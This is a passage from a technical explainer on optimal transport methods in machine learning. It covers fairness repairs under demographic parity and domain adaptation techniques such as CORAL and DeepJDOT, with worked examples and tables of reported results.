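| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Logistic regression: ratio | Random forest: error | Random forest: ratio |
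|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.50 | 0.168 | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 0.213 | 0.94 | 0.215 | 1.09 |
| Jointly, averaged destinations | 0.218 | 0.94 | 0.227 | 1.10 |
| Jointly, split points | 0.208 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 1.00 |

(The ratio is women's rate of high predicted income divided by men's.)

Joint transport had a lower error than separate repair only when a point could be split among several destinations. Moving each point to the average of its destinations, which also shrinks the spread in entropic transport, did worse than separate repair, which ignores the correlations between features. The differences in the ratio are less informative because each has a margin of error of about 0.1.

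Splitting can give copies of the same person different predictions, so a real decision would have to pick one at random. *Repairing without Retraining*, a 2019 paper on a related randomised repair, warns that a rejected loan applicant could then apply again. The split points also cover only the people in the sample, but *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (2021) extends the maps to new people.

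Recent work has focused on computing barycentres of many features. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) also proposes repairing features and outcomes together, so that the outcomes in the training data have the same distribution in every group. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares several algorithms by training logistic regression on the repaired data. Most of the algorithms made the predictions fairer. Those that work directly on the sample tended to make predictions fairer but less accurate, while those that train a neural network tended to preserve accuracy but leave part of the gap between groups.

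### Stopping part of the way

For predictions, a partial move can be a good compromise. Moving every score halfway to the barycentre halves the Wasserstein distance between the groups, with only a quarter of the squared change that a full move requires (0.69 instead of 2.75 in the example).

Moving features only part of the way to the barycentre can leave group membership just as easy to predict. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, one group is spread evenly between K and K + 1, and the other between −K − 1 and −K. With K = 10, the groups still do not overlap after moving 95% of the way, so a classifier can identify everyone's group without error. The Wasserstein distance between the groups has fallen by 95%, but how well a classifier can tell them apart depends on how much their distributions overlap.

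They therefore propose a random repair, which moves each person all the way to the shared target distribution with probability λ and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The two distributions then overlap by at least λ. The transport cost is λ times that of a full repair, compared with λ² times for moving everyone a fraction λ of the way. The table shows the λ at which the ratio on the Adult dataset reached 0.8, allowing for sampling error.

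| Classifier | Repair | λ | Share of full transport cost, in theory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Everyone part of the way | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.214 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.207 |
| Random forest | Everyone part of the way | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| Random forest | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.193 |

Random repair had the lower error with both classifiers, even though it moved the data twice as much for the random forest. The size of the edit was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy lost. One likely reason is that random repair leaves many people's features exactly as they were in the classifier's training data. However, it treats two people with identical features in the same group differently.

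### Fair classifiers

A classifier must give a definite answer, which changes the transport problem. If a person's probability of being a positive case is 0.7, the answer 1 is wrong with probability 0.3 and the answer 0 with probability 0.7. In both cases, the chance of error is the distance from the probability to the answer. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, use this to show that the lowest error rate under parity is again the value of a barycentre problem. The cost is now plain distance, and the shared distribution may put mass only on the possible answers. Their theorem covers any number of groups and classes, and leads to a simple method:

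1. Train a model that estimates each person's class probabilities.
2. Find the share of each answer, equal for all groups, that minimises the weighted transport cost.
3. Transport each group's probabilities to those answers, choosing at random where mass has to split.

For example, suppose two groups of three people have probabilities {0.1, 0.3, 0.6} and {0.4, 0.8, 0.9}. Answering 1 whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 accepts one person from the first group and two from the second, with an error rate of 25%. Accepting one from each group would raise the error rate to 35%, while accepting two from each would raise it to 31.7%, the lowest rate possible under parity. With two classes, the method amounts to using a separate threshold for each group. Here it accepts the person with a probability of 0.3 in the first group and rejects the person with 0.4 in the second.

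Users can also allow the groups' rates to differ by up to a chosen α. If the distribution of the model's scores is known exactly, this limit holds even for a poor model, although a poor model makes more errors. In experiments on benchmark datasets, Xian and colleagues report precise control of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy when there was enough data. They also report better results than an earlier method by Alghamdi and colleagues, especially with many groups and classes.

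Their method did worse than covariance matching in the MiMiC experiments on biographies. But those experiments measured the gap in true positive rates, which demographic parity is not meant to close.

### Moving the idea into hidden representations

The label-aware version of LEACE already moves representations to a barycentre, but it matches only the groups' means. QLEACE, which Quirke and Belrose used on images, also matches the covariances. MiMiC instead moves one group's representations onto the other's.

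The experiments with label-aware LEACE and QLEACE suggested that using a separate map for each group can leave traces that identify the group. Sorting a single score avoids this because it makes the groups' scores indistinguishable, up to sampling error.

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) avoids such maps by using the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is the Wasserstein distance between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. The paper proves that, for a classifier's answers and a sensitive attribute, this measure is proportional to a weighted sum of the violations of demographic parity. Reducing it therefore promotes parity, but it doesn't specify where each representation should go and so doesn't identify the smallest edit.

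### Using group membership to decide

The barycentre method requires people's groups at prediction time to find their ranks. Collecting this information may infringe their privacy, as *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) acknowledges, and using it may be illegal. Feldman and colleagues discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US case in which an employer set aside the results of a promotion test because they had disparate impact. The Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment, or discrimination based directly on group membership. A repair that adjusts scores by group could face the same charge.

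Removing the group label from the inputs is not an adequate alternative, because other features often reveal it. A system could guess the group, as MiMiC does, but parity would then hold between the guessed groups, not necessarily the true ones. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) addresses part of the privacy problem by adapting the barycentre method to limit what its output reveals about any individual in the data. Whether a decision may depend on group membership at all is a legal and moral question.

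### When the outcomes differ between groups

Parity can conflict with accuracy even for a perfect classifier. If 30% of one group and 50% of an equally large group are positive cases, equal acceptance rates cause errors for at least 10% of people. Xian and colleagues point out that the conflict can remain even when base rates are equal. If everyone in one group has a 0.6 probability of being positive, while 60% of an equally large group are certain positives and the rest certain negatives, parity raises the lowest possible error rate from 20% to 24%.

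Feldman and colleagues reply that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the earlier accuracy came from discriminatory decisions. This argument is persuasive when the outcome is itself a past decision, such as whom a company hired. It is weaker when the outcome is something like an illness, because a doctor who misses cases to equalise rates harms the patients. The theorems treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so they measure the accuracy lost to parity only against that record.

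Equal distributions also don't ensure equal error rates. Suppose 20 of 100 people in one group and 50 of 100 in another would repay a loan, and a bank that ranks everyone perfectly accepts 30 from each. It accepts everyone in the first group who would repay but only 60% of those in the second, and its decisions are correct for 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Del Barrio and colleagues list equal accuracy as a separate criterion, which requires knowing the true outcomes. Another option is to require parity only among people with the same true outcome, and the 2025 work on text classification extends its result to this case.

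### Who counts as comparable

In the example with scores {2, 4, 6} and {4, 6, 11}, two people start with a score of 6. The score rises to 8.5 for the person in group A and falls to 5 for the person in group B. A principle of individual fairness would require treating them alike because their original scores are equal. The barycentre method instead pairs the person from A with the person from B who scored 11, because both are at the top of their groups.

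The principle behind this, as Chzhen and colleagues state it, is that candidates with the same rank within their groups should receive the same salary. This principle makes sense if the original scores understate the skills of everyone in A without changing their order. A Texas law that Feldman and colleagues mention similarly treats students as comparable by their rank within a school, giving the top 10% of each high school's class a place at the University of Texas. But if A has lower scores because its members have less experience, the top members of the two groups may not be equally qualified.

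As with counterfactual representations, the data can't determine which pairing is right. But sorting has the advantage of never reversing the order of two people within a group.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) takes a separate barycentre at each level of a further variable, so the groups are compared only within each level. If the variable is profession, average predictions for men and women may still differ overall, because men and women may enter the professions at different rates. The choice of variable therefore determines which differences between the groups remain.

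## Adapting a network to shifted data

Transport, which fairness methods use to remove differences between groups of people, can also reduce differences between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. In *DeepJDOT*, Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018) trained a digit classifier on photographs of house numbers. The classifier read only 60.7% of handwritten digits correctly, while the same architecture trained on handwritten digits reached 98.7%. Labelling the new data would solve the problem, but this is often expensive. Unsupervised domain adaptation instead tries to find a classifier that works on an unlabelled target dataset, using that dataset and a labelled source dataset.

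### What can change between two datasets

Let x be an input or its representation, and y its class. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, describe two common assumptions about what has changed:

- Covariate shift: the distribution of x changes, but the probability of each class given x stays the same. A hospital may start to see older patients, while any given scan still means what it did.
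- Changed class proportions: some classes become more common, but the distribution of x within each class stays the same. A disease may spread, while scans of sick and healthy people look as they did before.

Transport methods assume that some transformation T has changed the inputs but not their labels, as when a new scanner produces darker images. If we knew T, we could apply it to the labelled source examples and train a classifier on the result. Since we don't, these methods estimate T as the map from source to target that moves the inputs least overall.

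This is the same assumption that was used to interpret a transport map as a counterfactual, but researchers can check it more easily here. They withhold the target labels during adaptation, then use them to test whether the map sent each class to the right place.

### Matching covariances by whitening and recolouring

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called CORAL (correlation alignment). It first rescales every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 in each dataset, and then matches the covariances:

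1. Compute the covariance matrices Σs and Σt, and add the identity matrix to each so that both have inverses.
2. Multiply the source points by Σs^(-1/2), which whitens them.
3. Multiply the result by Σt^(1/2), which gives them the target's correlations.
4. Train a classifier on the moved source points with their original labels, and apply it to the target.

CORAL's full map is Σt^(1/2) Σs^(-1/2). Brenier's theorem implies that this is the optimal transport map only if the matrix is symmetric. Its transpose is Σs^(-1/2) Σt^(1/2), so it is symmetric exactly when the two covariance matrices commute, meaning the two clouds stretch along the same perpendicular axes. Suppose the source has variances 16 and 1 along two axes, and the target is the same cloud rotated by 45 degrees. Without the added identity, CORAL moves points by an average squared distance of 9, while the Gaussian map produces the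 same covariance with an average of 7.43.

Sun and colleagues did not compare the two maps, so their results can't show whether the extra movement does harm. They tested CORAL on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from an online shop, a webcam and a better camera. With features from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, CORAL raised the average accuracy from 65.5% to 69.4%, while a rival method that keeps and aligns only the main directions of variation lowered it to 59.4%. On product reviews, CORAL raised accuracy by less, from 76.7% to 78.0%. Accuracy hardly changed whether Sun and colleagues added the whole identity matrix to the covariances, a small fraction of it or nothing, so matching the covariances precisely doesn't seem to have been essential.

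### Moving the labelled examples

Courty and colleagues match the whole samples instead. They compute an entropic coupling between source and target points, move each source point to the average of its destinations, and train a new classifier on the moved points. This classifier takes new target inputs directly, so the method, unlike steering, never has to map a point that was not in the sample.

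One version also uses the source labels to compute the coupling by adding a penalty when a target point receives mass from source points of different classes.

The condition under which transport gives true counterfactuals also applies here. Courty and colleagues prove for finite samples that exact transport recovers shifts and stretches along perpendicular axes, but their proof does not cover rotations. They tested how quickly the method fails under rotation by taking two interlocking crescents, one per class, and rotating them to make the target. The table shows the percentage of errors on new target points.

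| Rotation | No adaptation | Exact transport | Entropic transport with class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 10.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 40° | 31.2 | 10.9 | 1.3 |
| 50° | 40.0 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| 90° | 82.8 | 50.7 | 50.8 |

When the crescents are rotated by 90 degrees, transport does no better than guessing. Courty and colleagues point out that rotating them the other way would have given a similar cloud with the labels swapped, so the direction of rotation can't be determined from the unlabelled target points.

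They then tested the method on images of digits, faces and objects. The table gives the average accuracy of a classifier that uses simple features and copies the label of the nearest moved source point.

| Method | Digits | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.7 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| Exact transport | 50.0 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Entropic transport | 59.2 | 54.9 | 42.3 |
| Entropic transport with class penalty | 63.9 | 55.9 | 47.7 |

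The coupling with the least transport cost gave the lowest accuracy of the three on every task. Averaging over several destinations probably helps because it makes each point's new position depend less on a single noisy match. But the comparison favours the regularised versions, because Courty and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on labelled target images, and exact transport has no penalty to tune. A user with no target labels could not choose the strengths this way.

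### Estimating a linear map

Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, use the Gaussian map with means and covariances estimated from the samples. They assume that a map of this form produced the target and ask how many samples are needed to find it.

Write r for the trace of a covariance matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, which roughly counts the directions that carry much of the variance. If r is similar in both datasets and each supplies n samples, the average distance between the estimated and the true destination of a point is, with high probability, at most about a constant times

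r / √n.

Flamary and colleagues call this rate dimension-free because the power of n does not depend on the dimension d. The label is a little generous, since their theorem also requires all the eigenvalues to lie between two fixed positive bounds, which makes r grow in proportion to d. If n also grows in proportion to d, the error stays constant relative to the typical length of a data point, which grows like √d. This is still far better than for a general transport map, where the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with d.

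They also reverse the direction of the edit. They leave the source classifier unchanged and apply the inverse map to each target input, rather than moving the source data and retraining. This is useful when retraining the network would take too much compute. If the true map preserves labels, the error on the target approaches the lowest possible error as the number of samples grows, even with no target labels.

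In one test, they applied a motion blur to handwritten digits of 784 pixels. The general linear map needed about 1,000 images of each kind, sharp and blurred, before its error began to fall at the predicted rate. A map restricted to convolutions, which apply the same filter everywhere in the image, was already quite accurate with ten. With enough images, both maps let a classifier trained on sharp digits read blurred ones about as well as one trained on blurred digits. (For convolutions, the method treats both covariance matrices as diagonal in the same basis of spatial frequencies, so they commute and CORAL without the added identity gives the same map.) The test shows that the map can be learned when it exists, but the linear assumption was true by construction because motion blur is linear.

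### The bound that motivates matching

Many methods train the network's features to match, so they change the representation of both datasets at once. A bound on the target error provides their usual justification. Let ε_s(h) and ε_t(h) be the errors of a classifier h on the source and the target, and suppose that h's output changes by at most K when its input moves by one unit. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, prove that

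ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h) + 2K · W1 + J.

W1 is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target features, computed from unsquared distances. J is the joint error, the smallest ε_s(h*) + ε_t(h*) that any single classifier h* of the same kind can achieve.

The proof compares h with this best classifier h*. If the optimal coupling sends a source point x to a target point y, each classifier's output changes by at most K‖x − y‖ between the two points, so the gap between the classifiers changes by at most 2K‖x − y‖. Averaging over the coupling shows that h and h* disagree on the target by at most 2K · W1 more than on the source. Their disagreement on the source is at most ε_s(h) + ε_s(h*), and the error of h on the target is at most ε_t(h*) plus their disagreement there. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

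Source labels are enough to estimate ε_s(h), and unlabelled points are enough for W1. But estimating J requires target labels, as *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes. Methods based on the bound therefore reduce the other two terms and rely on J staying small.

### Training the features to match

Shen and colleagues turn the bound into a training method. W1 equals the largest difference between the source and target averages of any function whose slope is at most 1, so they train a second network, the critic, to approximate that function:

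1. Draw 32 source examples and 32 target examples.
2. Update the critic five times to widen the difference between its average outputs on the two sets, with a penalty that keeps its slope close to 1.
3. Update the feature extractor to reduce this difference and the classification loss on the source.
4. Update the classifier on the labelled source examples, and repeat.

This is adversarial training with a different score. As in LinEAS, the loss puts no price on movement.

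The training loss also includes W1 but not K, and a small W1 alone doesn't guarantee a small bound. Dividing every feature by ten divides W1 by ten, but the classifier must then be ten times as steep to give the same outputs, so K · W1 stays the same.

The table shows average accuracy on product reviews and on photographs of objects. Every method except the first adds a penalty on the difference between the source and target features. Deep CORAL penalises the difference in their covariances.

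| Method | Reviews | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.84 | 85.44 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 81.22 | 92.03 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 80.74 | 87.67 |
| Deep CORAL | 82.16 | 90.76 |
| Wasserstein distance | 82.43 | 92.74 |

On reviews, matching covariances achieved nearly all of the gain. On objects, the Wasserstein distance beat Deep CORAL by about two points, but the maximum mean discrepancy by less than one. Shen and colleagues report each method's best result from a search over its settings, so differences this small may disappear when settings are chosen without target labels.

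### When matching exchanges the labels

The joint error J depends on the features, so training the source and target features to match can increase it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. The source is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and points above −1/2 belong to class 1. The target is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and points below 3/2 belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either dataset, so J is 0.

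Suppose we now add 1 to every source point and subtract 1 from every target point. Both datasets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any classifier that is right about a source point is wrong about the target point in the same place, so J rises to 1, and a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target point wrong.

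Optimal transport produces the same error. Matching the points in sorted order gives the map x + 2, which sends the source's class 1 onto the target's class 0 with a mean squared distance of 4. The map 1 − x would match every label correctly, but its mean squared distance is 4.33. Without adaptation, a threshold at −1/2 would assign every target point to class 1 and be right half the time, whereas after transport and retraining the classifier is wrong on every target point.

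### Transporting features and labels together

One response is to make the cost depend on labels as well as position. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, choose the coupling and the classifier together, and show that this minimises a bound on the target error. The target has no labels, so the classifier's own predictions stand in for them. DeepJDOT applies the idea inside a neural network. The cost of pairing source example i with target example j is

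α‖g(x_i) − g(x_j)‖² + β L(y_i, f(g(x_j))),

where g computes the features, f classifies them, L is the classification loss, and α and β are weights. Each training step has two parts:

1. Hold the network fixed and compute the optimal coupling between a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples.
2. Hold the coupling fixed and update the network to lower the cost of the matched pairs, plus the usual classification loss on the source.

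The label term pushes the prediction for each target example towards the labels of the source examples matched with it. The table shows the method's accuracy when adapting a network from house numbers to handwritten digits, and from plain handwritten digits to the same digits on patches of colour photographs.

| Method | House numbers to handwritten | Plain to photographic background |
|---|---|---|
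| No adaptation | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| Deep CORAL | 59.6 | 66.5 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Joint transport, distances between pixels | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepJDOT | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Training on target labels | 98.7 | 96.8 |

DeepJDOT nearly matched a network trained on target labels. Most of its advantage over the pixel version must come from measuring distance between learned features, since both use the label term. This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of cost function matters. Removing the label term lowered accuracy on the photographic backgrounds from 92.4% to 82.3%, but by less than a point on a third, easier pair of digit datasets.

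On a harder task, adapting from computer renderings of objects to photographs, DeepJDOT raised average accuracy from 28.0% to 66.9%, though accuracy on the car class fell from 94.7% to 87.3%.

The method depends on the classifier's early predictions being mostly right. In the example on the line, a threshold at −1/2 puts every target point in class 1. The label term is then the same for every coupling, so the optimal coupling is still x + 2, which exchanges all the labels. Damodaran and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when they left out the classification loss on the source, and suggest that the network was then fitting its own noisy labels.

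### When class proportions change

All methods that match whole distributions have trouble when class proportions change. If classes A and B each make up half of the source, but 90% and 10% of the target, every map that reproduces the target, including the optimal one, must move 40% of the total mass from B to A. In the same way, matching men's biographies to women's had to turn engineers into nurses.

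Suppose that A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both datasets, and B between 2 and 3, so that only the proportions of the two classes differ. The table shows what happens to a classifier if we move the source points and put the new boundary midway between the two classes, or at the point where they meet.

| What the map matches | Transport cost | New boundary | Errors on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
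| Nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.7 | 27% |
| Mean and variance | 0.78 | 0.7 | 27% |
| Whole distribution | 1.11 | 0.56 | 40% |

The original classifier was already perfect, and the map that produces the closest match reduces its accuracy the most. Each map moves the points as little as possible for a map of its kind, so minimizing movement does not prevent this loss.

Training the features to match has the same limit. Any classifier that uses the matched features must assign the same share of both datasets to class A, as under demographic parity, although the true shares are 50% and 90%. Its error rates on the two datasets therefore add up to at least 40%, so a network with no errors on the source must misclassify at least 40% of the target.

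Zhao and colleagues prove a more general, information-theoretic lower bound on the joint error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which learn invariant features and minimise the source error are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. This is a fair criticism of the objective, but in practice training may stop well short of exactly matching the feature distributions and so do less harm.

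The experiments above could hardly have exposed the problem, because their classes were balanced or nearly so. The review dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in every product category. In the digit tests, Damodaran and colleagues drew 50 source images of each digit for every batch, and the ten digits are about equally common in the handwritten target sets. Courty and colleagues say that their class penalty needs equal proportions but still works when the differences are small.

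### Reweighting and leaving mass unmatched

If we knew the target's proportions, we could reweight the source to match them before transporting it. In the example, each source point in A would get a weight of 1.8 and each point in B a weight of 0.2. The source would then also be 90% A, and the optimal map would move nothing.

We can estimate the target's class proportions from the original classifier's predictions if each class looks the same in both datasets. Suppose the classifier assigns 95% of A and 10% of B to class A on held-out source data, and assigns 86.5% of the target to class A. If p is the target's true share of A, then 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.865, so p is 0.9.

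Partial transport avoids the estimate by matching only a share m of the mass. It minimises the same cost, but the coupling's row and column totals may fall below their prescribed values as long as all its entries sum to m. With m = 0.6 in the example, all of the source's class A and a fifth of its class B stay where they are, and the rest of B remains unmatched. With m = 0.8, 20% of the mass has to cross between the classes again. The user still has to choose m, and the best choice depends on the unknown proportions.

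Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed share with a price. In its simplest form it charges τ for each unit of mass left unmatched on either side:

minimise Σ C_ij P_ij + τ (unmatched source mass + unmatched target mass).

Pairing one unit of mass adds the squared distance C_ij to the objective and removes 2τ in penalties, so the method never pairs points whose squared distance exceeds 2τ. Other versions use a smoother penalty, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coupling's totals and the prescribed ones. As τ grows, all these versions approach ordinary transport.

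Both approaches also help with small batches, where class proportions differ by chance. If two classes are equally common, each class's share differs by about 10 percentage points on average between two random batches of 32, and by about 2.5 between two batches of 500. Ordinary transport between the batches has to move that share of the mass across classes, even when the full datasets have the same class proportions.

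But a limit on distance separates the classes only if they lie further apart than the shift has moved them. Suppose a new camera also adds 2 to every target value in the example, so the target's class A lies between 2 and 3, exactly where the source has class B. Partial transport with m = 0.5 now pairs the source's B with the target's A at zero transport cost. Ordinary transport with the corrected weights would find the right map, x + 2. But those weights depend on the target's class proportions, which the original classifier can no longer estimate because it mistakes the target's A for B.

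A few target labels can resolve this ambiguity. Courty and colleagues tested their method with three labelled target images per class. When they used these labels only to train the final classifier, entropic transport with the class penalty reached 46.6% accuracy on photographs of objects. Accuracy rose to 55.6% when they also assigned infinite cost to pairing a labelled target image with a source image of another class. Excluding pairs can only raise the minimum transport cost, so the more accurate coupling was less minimal.
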